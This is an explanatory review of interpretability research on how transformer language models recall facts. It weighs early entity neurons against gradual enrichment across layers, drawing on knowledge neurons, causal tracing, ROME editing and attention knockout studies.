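# Do language models retrieve facts through a few early neurons or build them up across layers?

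## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. After the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a well-trained model gives the highest probability to "German". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must get it from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call this factual recall and study it within mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as work on a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

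A prompt of this kind names a subject and a relation. The subject, also called an entity, is the person, place or thing the prompt is about (Angela Merkel). The relation is a property of the subject (mother tongue), and the model has to supply the value of that property, called the attribute (German).

Researchers disagree about how a model gets from the name to the attribute. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model builds up the meaning of an entity over many layers or fetches a compact representation through a few localized access points. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "retrieval". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) points out that it could mean a continuous accumulation of information or the single point at which a representation becomes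 rich enough to yield the answer. Whether access is localized matters in practice, because an engineer could switch off a single neuron that gives access to everything a model holds about Merkel, but would have no such switch if a dozen layers shared the work.

### From the prompt to the prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually take one token each, but names often take several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "Angela" starts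 with the same vector whether "Merkel" or "Davis" comes next.

From here on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and add their results back, and those results stay there unless a later layer cancels them.

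Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). If x(l) is the residual stream at one position after layer l, then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the attention part and m(l) the output of the MLP part. The formula leaves out some normalization steps and constant terms. Starting from the embedding x(0) and applying the update L times gives

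x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

so the final vector is a plain sum. Much of the dispute comes down to which terms of this sum, at the position of the name, carry the information about Merkel. The additive form can mislead, though, because the terms are not independent: m(9) is a function of everything that earlier layers wrote, and changing m(2) may change every term after it.

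Attention moves information between positions by adding a weighted mixture of the information at other positions to the current one. In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the "Angela" position never receives anything from "Merkel". The whole name is first available at its final token, the last subject token, and most of the experiments focus on that position. Combining the pieces of a name into one representation there is called detokenization.

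Word order matters for the same reason. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the model can use the words "mother tongue" when it processes "Merkel". In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes first, so the model computes the same representation at the name as it would if the prompt went on to ask for her profession.

The MLP works on each position separately. It takes that position's current vector and returns another of the same length, using only that vector and its own parameters.

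The model makes its prediction at the last position of the prompt, the word "is". It turns the final vector there into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Information about Merkel therefore has to move from the "Merkel" position to the "is" position, and only attention can move it.

### An MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them that most later work has adopted. Each neuron i has an input vector kᵢ, its key, and an output vector vᵢ, its value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with the key, passes the result through a non-linear function f, and obtains a single number, the activation cᵢ. It then adds up the output vectors in proportion to their activations:

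m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, with cᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

On this view, the key detects a pattern in the input, and the value is what the layer writes when the pattern is present, much as a lookup table returns the entry for a matching key. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose pattern is absent contributes nothing. In newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the activation is the product of two such comparisons with the input, but the sum has the same form.

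A layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The small 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total.

A single neuron can in principle recognise a two-token name. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a 2023 series of posts on factual recall, wrote down the simplest case, which for our example would be

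c = ReLU(is_Angela + is_Merkel − 1)

where each term is 1 if the token is present and 0 if not. With both tokens the activation is 1. With only one of them it is 0, and with neither it is ReLU(−1), also 0. The neuron is a logical AND.

A neuron's output vector can carry several facts at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When that neuron is active, the layer writes 0.9 times a direction for "San Francisco", 1.0 times a direction for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times a direction for "designed by Joseph Strauss". They add that real features seldom line up with single neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a working hypothesis in the field, this is because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them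 directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so each neuron takes part in many features. If this is also true of entities, there may be no single "Merkel neuron" to find.

### The two accounts and their predictions

In the compact retrieval account, one or a few neurons in an early layer respond to an entity's name and give access to what the model has stored about the entity. Yona and colleagues call such a neuron an entity cell. In the gradual enrichment account, early attention gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. Many successive MLP layers then add attributes there gradually, and attention passes the relevant one to the end of the prompt.

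| | Compact retrieval | Gradual enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that matter for one entity | One or a few, the same for every fact about it | Many, and different ones for different facts |
| Layers that must act on the subject | One early layer does the decisive work | Several, each building on the ones before |
| How the attribute becomes readable | Abruptly, once the neuron has fired | By degrees, over a range of layers |
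| Removing one neuron | Recall fails for that entity and no other | Little changes |
| Switching one neuron on | Facts about the entity appear, even without its name | At most a slight push towards them |

The posts from Google DeepMind explain the first two rows. If neurons compute the AND directly on the tokens of the name, the MLP layers work in parallel, and cutting the connections between them should do no harm. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, because the AND is the same whichever fact the prompt is about.

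The suddenness in the third row is weak evidence by itself. The same posts describe a process called hash and lookup, in which early layers scramble a name into a code unlike the code for any other name, and later layers map that code to attributes. This takes several layers, yet in its pure form it predicts a sudden jump in readability where the scrambling ends and the lookup begins. Conversely, one neuron might identify Merkel in a single step and later layers might load her attributes slowly, which would look gradual to anyone who tracked only the word "German".

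The two accounts are also extremes, and a model could fall between them. A mechanism that used three neurons in each of five layers, for example, would fit neither account well.

### Storage, recognition and availability

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: where the model stores a fact, where it recognises the entity the fact is about, and where the attribute becomes available.

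A stored fact is in the model's parameters even when the model isn't running. Recognition and availability both occur during a run. Recognition is the point at which the network's state distinguishes Angela Merkel from every other Angela. Availability is the point after which the subject's vector contains enough information for the rest of the model to produce "German".

A model can recognize a subject in one layer, store a fact about it in others, and have the attribute available only later. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 responds to "Angela Merkel" and writes a vector that identifies her but contains nothing about languages. MLPs in layers 5 and 8 respond to that vector, and each adds part of what makes "German" the answer. The model then recognizes Merkel in layer 2, stores the fact mainly in the weights of layers 5 and 8, and has the attribute available after layer 8. If someone switches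 off the neuron in layer 2, the model will no longer answer "German", and they may wrongly conclude that the fact was stored in that neuron.

Hochman and colleagues make a similar point about whole layers. A layer that the answer depends on may extract part of the attribute from the parameters, prepare the representation so that a later layer can extract the attribute, or convert something already extracted into a form the model can decode. An experiment that shows only that the layer is needed cannot distinguish between these roles.

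### Ways of reading and changing a model's state

In vocabulary projection, researchers apply the model's last step to an intermediate vector, as if it were the final one, and see which words score highest. The method needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers encode information in the same way as the last layer, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves called naive. Where this assumption fails, the highest-scoring words can look like noise even though the information is present. If the score for "German" rises slowly through the layers, the fact might therefore have been present much earlier and only slowly converted into the last layer's encoding.

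Probing trains a small classifier on intermediate vectors, for example to tell German speakers from French speakers, and tests it on names left out of its training. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. This distinction is central to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, in which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence of association cannot support a claim about the effects of an intervention.

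Ablation removes or alters a component's output to test whether the model needs it. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Negative ablation multiplies the activation by a negative number. With a factor of −2, a neuron that would have written cv writes −2cv, a change three times as large as deleting it. If recall then fails, the neuron can evidently disrupt recall, but deleting it might have had a much smaller effect.

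In injection, researchers instead set a neuron's activation by hand. For example, they might give the model "The mother tongue of X is", switch on the supposed Merkel neuron at the X, and see whether the model predicts "German".

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, say from the Merkel prompt into "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". It is more selective than ablation because the two prompts differ only in their subject, but for the same reason it finds only the components that respond to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will miss any component that detects a political leader or makes the model answer with a country, since both prompts activate it equally.

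### Why necessity and sufficiency are different tests

A component is necessary for an answer if the model fails to give the answer without it, and sufficient if supplying it is enough to produce the answer. Ablation tests necessity, as does patching an activation from the Gates run into the Merkel run to see whether "German" disappears. Injection tests sufficiency, as does patching an activation from the Merkel run into the Gates run to see whether "German" appears.

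Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that neither result implies the other. Suppose two neurons, A and B, feed a third component that produces the answer. If the third component needs both, removing either one destroys the answer, but supplying only one doesn't produce it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If the third component needs only one of them, supplying A is enough, but removing A changes nothing because B is still there. In this second case, A would look unimportant in an ablation study even if it contributed to the answer in every normal run. Some networks also contain backup components that become active only after the original component is damaged, which hides its role.

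A component can also be sufficient to restore an output without producing it alone. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Patching in that neuron's activation alone restores "Prize", although the head and both words are necessary in a normal run, because the patched activation already contains the result of the earlier computation. Later layers raise the same difficulty because they still run after an intervention. If activating a neuron in layer 2 makes the model output "German", the neuron gives access to the fact, but twenty later layers may have supplied the content, as they would under gradual enrichment.

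Necessity is a weak test, because any component the model needs to process English at all is necessary for it to answer "German". A claim about a Merkel neuron therefore needs a comparison with other people. Removing the neuron should leave the answer for Bill Gates unchanged.

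## Early searches for where facts are stored

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried to find where language models store facts by looking for the components that correct answers depend on. Two of these searches shaped most later work. One scored individual neurons in BERT, and the other traced information through the layers of GPT-2 XL.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

BERT is an older kind of transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied a version with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. They hypothesized that a small set of neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, expresses each fact. To find the ones for Ireland's capital, they gave BERT "The capital of Ireland is" with a blank at the end and scored each neuron at the blank's position by how much it contributed to the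 prediction "Dublin".

The score comes from a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the probability of "Dublin" changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. One gradient alone can mislead. If the probability is already close to its maximum, a slight change makes no difference, even if the neuron did a lot to raise it. Integrated gradients instead increase the activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and add up the gradients along the way:

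Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation, and P′ is the gradient at that point. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Computed exactly, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the probability of the right answer when that one neuron's activation is set to zero. The score therefore estimates how necessary the neuron is.

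A high-scoring neuron might only help with grammar or with a particular word in the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used paraphrases of each fact, assuming that these would share the neurons for the fact and little else. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 27,738 facts and an average of 8.63 wordings for each relation. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, and then kept only those shared by enough of the wordings.

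This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. That number depends partly on the procedure, because the threshold for keeping a neuron started at 70% of the wordings and the researchers adjusted it until the average for each relation lay between two and five neurons. The result therefore can't show that BERT uses only about four neurons for a fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Both interventions changed the probability by less than 2% when applied to neurons that Dai and colleagues had picked by strong activation alone. This contrast shows that the score finds influential neurons, which is what it selects for, but the right answer keeps much of its probability without them.

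They also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the selected neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The model dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new one in 34.4%. When they made the same change to random neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0%.

The small number of neurons per fact suggests compact retrieval, but an entity cell for Ireland should respond to the name alone, and knowledge neurons don't. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject, about the same as on random texts. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the subject-only texts the blank replaced a random word. The neurons also lie late in the network and at the position of the answer. They seem to promote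 "Dublin" after the model has combined "Ireland" with "capital". Either a single early neuron or gradual enrichment of the subject in earlier layers could equally well precede that step.

### Objections to knowledge neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, and found one neuron in BERT for the singular and another for the plural. The search found the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Zeroing it made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, including words not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together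 rather than a rule of grammar.

By their measures, grammar was as localized as facts, and in the same top layers. This shows that the search finds neurons that make certain output words more likely, whether or not a fact is involved. It doesn't by itself refute the idea of knowledge neurons, since a model could keep both kinds of information in single neurons.

The limited effect of these edits is a more serious problem. Editing the grammar neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. If those neurons held the fact, editing them should control the answer more reliably.

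The method also assumes that paraphrases of a fact share neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Knowledge Localization*. They scored each fact by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one. In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all placed the same 77% of facts below the cut-off for consistency. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but the facts above it also scored low, averaging 0.16 under Dai's method, compared with 0.03 for the rest.

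Chen and colleagues then zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.04 out of 1 on the other wordings, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once worked better but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact.

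*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and denies that the neurons store anything. It repeats Dai's method on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons and finds the same few neurons for nearly all of them, whether the answer is "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. On this interpretation, the neurons route information, and Dai's method finds neurons that influence an answer rather than neurons that store it. Twenty prompts and one layer are limited evidence for a general claim, but it is hard to explain why the same neurons recur across unrelated facts if they store those facts.

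Researchers still use the attribution method to search for neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons connected with knowledge about social bias and then strengthens them. But fewer researchers now accept that each fact has a fixed handful of neurons. Yona and colleagues still give single neurons a decisive role in their work on early entity cells, and the objections to Dai's late neurons don't settle whether those cells exist.

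### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked at the whole path from the subject to the answer. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching and runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model gets the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
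2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The model can no longer identify the subject well and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation back in its place. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

If o is the right answer and h the restored activation, the indirect effect of h is

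IE(h) = P(o | noisy subject, h restored) − P(o | noisy subject)

An activation with a large indirect effect carries information that helps restore the right answer despite the noise. Restoring an activation can normally recover at most the total effect of the noise, which is the difference in the right answer's probability between the clean and corrupted runs. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

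Meng and colleagues found the large effects they expected at the last token of the prompt, just before the prediction. They also found an earlier site at the last subject token, in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this position had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The location holds on average but not for every name. In a prompt about "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", which is enough to suggest Microsoft.

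A second experiment tested whether the MLPs process the restored information or only pass it on. Meng and colleagues again restored the residual stream at one layer, but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. The restored vector could still travel up the residual stream, but the MLPs above could no longer respond to it. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

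A low-layer vector contains enough information to identify the Space Needle, but MLPs must process it further before the model can output "Seattle". In higher layers, that processing is largely complete. From this, Meng and colleagues proposed an early version of gradual enrichment, in which each middle-layer MLP recalls properties of the subject.

### One layer or a window of layers

Meng and colleagues got the 6.6 points by restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers together, because restoring one layer at a time generally had negligible effects. The peak they report at layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22, more than a fifth of this 48-layer model. They took the weak effects of single layers as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

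Restoring a window of ten MLP layers could produce a peak whether one layer is decisive or each contributes a little. The peak at layer 17 in GPT-2 XL therefore does not by itself show that the model looks up the fact there. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the window with single layers. If one MLP were decisive, restoring it alone should recover much of what the window recovers.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the effects of restoring GPT-2 XL's MLP layers one at a time and in groups of neighbouring layers. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

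Researchers have suggested two reasons why restoring a window of layers has more effect than restoring single layers. The layers may jointly perform a computation that none could perform alone. Or restoring the window may only limit interference from the noise. When researchers restore a single layer, the layers just above it still work on a corrupted residual stream and may overwrite its output with misleading information. Restoring a window prevents this because those layers are restored too. Only the first explanation would directly support gradual enrichment.

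The results also depend on the use of noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing but replaced the subject with a real alternative, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a peak two to five times as high as substitution did, and with a window of five layers, the clear bump around layer 16 almost disappeared under substitution. They recommend substitution because the model was not trained on such noise, which may disrupt its internal mechanisms in ways unrelated to the missing fact. However, they do not call the original results illusory.

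The weak single-layer effects are evidence against the idea that one MLP in the middle of GPT-2 XL is decisive. They are weaker evidence against an early neuron that only identifies the subject, because restoring such a neuron's output adds a clean signal to a vector still full of noise, and the later layers may fail to detect it.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Meng and colleagues offered a further argument for their account: they could change a fact by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output matrix W as a table that turns a key, the pattern of activations over the layer's neurons, into an output vector. They average the key k\* for the subject over several contexts, and search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. The new matrix is

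Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and the vector Λ is chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. Of all matrices that meet this condition, this one changes the outputs for other keys least. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Because the key spans all the neurons in the layer, even a perfect edit says nothing about a single neuron for the subject.

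The edits were narrow. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make a model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but the edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work best where tracing places the fact. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They then edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. Edits within layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited in this model, worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside that range.

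The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success over all facts and layers, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more variance for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

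The result undermines the use of edits as evidence for where a fact is stored. A strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh the vectors from five or ten others, so an edit at layer 6 may succeed because it overrides the old fact, wherever that was stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a starker case, in which optimized edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model did.

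The mismatch doesn't show that the traces are wrong or that facts have no location. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the activations carry information about the fact, which is a different question from where to edit it, and that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Tracing also doesn't measure storage directly, since it restores activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The mismatch is compatible with both accounts. Hochman and colleagues attribute it to the subject's representation having to pass through several layers, any of which an edit might exploit.

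Causal tracing is still widely used to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose layers 2 to 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, but adds that these weights don't store facts in isolation. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead picks layers by their gradients. The early MLP site isn't universal. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found it in GPT and Llama models, but found larger effects in early attention in Qwen models.

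The layer a fact traces to can also change when only the wording of the prompt changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with the same three words, so the model computes identical vectors at the name. The difference must come from what the model does with those vectors afterwards, or from the random noise. These are single examples, but they are a reason not to treat a traced layer as the place where a fact is stored.

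The extent to which tracing and editing disagree also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words over several passes. In both, zeroing MLPs and scoring them by gradients ranked the layers nearly the same way as tracing did. That ranking matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well past the layers where the tracing effects had faded.

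## Gradual enrichment of the subject in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied that process step by step, and their description became the best-known account of gradual enrichment.

Geva and colleagues studied the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. The prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", came from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their results describe successful recall.

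### When information reaches the end of the prompt

Only attention can carry information from the name to the last position, so the researchers blocked attention between the two and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They called this method attention knockout. Each attention head scores how relevant every earlier position is and turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the last position gets nothing directly from the blocked position in that layer.

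Information blocked in one layer could still reach the last position through the next, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking information from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position thus takes in the relation first and the subject later. This order held whether the prompt began with the subject or the relation.

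Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject, because both models rely heavily on the first position of a prompt, whatever word is there, and in many prompts that word is part of the subject's name. When the researchers left the first position open, the largest drop was 40%. In GPT-2, they also blocked all but one of the name's tokens. The prediction usually survived if the open token was the last one. Otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

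### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to see what the last subject token contains by the time attention reads it. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top words at layer 25 of GPT-2 included "Jr", "senior" and "Architects". At layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

They then needed a measure that would work for a thousand subjects without human judges. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a standard search algorithm and kept those with the exact name in the text or title. Otherwise, a paragraph about the 2004 Summer Olympics might have counted towards the 2020 Games. They split the remaining paragraphs, about 58 per subject for GPT-2, into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. This left a set A of about 1,154 tokens per subject. If T is the set of the 50 highest-scoring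 tokens in the projection, then

attributes rate = (number of tokens in both T and A) / 50

If 24 of the top 50 tokens for Angela Merkel, including "German" and "Berlin", occur in her set, the rate is 48%. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 50 random tokens would have a rate of about 2%.

The measure is broad, because it counts any word that occurs near the subject's name in Wikipedia. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If one of the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned a visit to Bangkok, "Bangkok" would count as an attribute. The rate therefore measures how closely the vector matches the subject's general topic, and a high rate doesn't mean the vector contains many correct facts.

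At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher at this token than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. The embeddings already contained some related words. The best single token of a name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the average of all the name's embeddings scored only 4.1% and 11.5%.

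### Which layers raise the rate

Geva and colleagues next zeroed the outputs of either the MLPs or attention at the last subject token, ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the effect on the attributes rate at a later layer (layer 40 in GPT-2). Zeroing early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88% on average, relative to its original value, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar contrast. Choe and colleagues later compared the two components in newer models.

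The researchers also looked at the neurons that contributed most to the MLP outputs in layers 1 to 20 of GPT-2. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the footballer Mark Walters, one in layer 10 promoted "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns". These neurons promote words related to many people, as gradual enrichment would predict, but the researchers chose the examples by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are. Their method would also overlook a neuron whose output identifies Bernstein in a form that only later layers can use.

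### How the model extracts the answer

The subject's vector may contain many attributes, but only one is needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention layer at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in GPT-2, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

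When attention promoted the answer to first place, the answer's average rank in the projection of the subject's vector was 999.5, so attention did more than copy a word that was already at the top. The attributes rate covers only the top 50 words in that projection, so a high rate doesn't show that the requested attribute was among them.

To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, the researchers replaced the subject's vector in later attention layers with an earlier version, from the embeddings or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, so the processing between those layers and the point of extraction matters. But much of the improvement in extraction came from the first layer alone, which suggests that the layers don't contribute equally.

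From these results, Geva and colleagues proposed a three-step account of recall:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the last subject token with many attributes.
2. Attention passes the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

The last step may also supply part of the fact. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights link a token of the subject's name to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In those cases, the subject's vector may only need to identify the iPod, and the head can provide "Apple".

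### Removing ten layers at once

The 88% drop is the main causal evidence that MLPs enrich the subject representation, but like the ten-layer windows in causal tracing, it can't show how much each layer contributes. Ten layers are a fifth of GPT-2 and more than a third of GPT-J. Zeroing them would remove the attributes if each layer added some of them, but also if one early neuron only identified the subject and layers above the window added the attributes.

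Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, zeroed early MLP outputs at the subject in five models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. The right answer's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability, fell by between 3.1 and 5.5. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 3.1 divides the odds of the answer by about 22. Zeroing an MLP's output removes everything it wrote, so, as Kukreja and colleagues point out, the result shows the importance of the complete outputs, and information about attributes may account for only part of the effect.

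They also measured that information more directly, by comparing how strongly MLP outputs promoted a subject's own attributes with how strongly they promoted another subject's. Unlike the attributes rate, this comparison controls for words that would suit almost any subject. MLP outputs promoted the subject's own attributes more strongly in all five models, though the difference was small in GPT-2 XL. Even with the final layer excluded, the difference peaked late in most models. It peaked at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and at layer 24 or 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the list of attributes.

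Removing the early layers therefore has a large effect, but the outputs that most visibly promote attributes come much later. The early layers might prepare the vector for later ones, or they might write attributes in a form that vocabulary projection can't detect.

### What vocabulary projection misses

Projection treats every layer as if it were the last, so the attributes rate could rise just because information already present becomes easier to read. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the severity of this problem depends on the model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often just the input word. Projection worked reasonably well for GPT-2, one of Geva and colleagues' two models.

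Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b that translate an intermediate vector h into Ah + b before projecting it, so that the result resembles the model's final prediction of the next word. This helps at the end of a prompt, but less at the subject. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the word "is" follows the name, so training a lens to predict the next word does little to make it show "German" at the name.

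Geva and colleagues acknowledged that poor readability in early layers could explain the rising rate. They thought it unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate was low at the embeddings and still rose in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. This is a good argument that the subject's vector gains related words between the first layer and the last, but a weaker one that it gains them gradually, since a slow change of encoding could still account for much of the rise.

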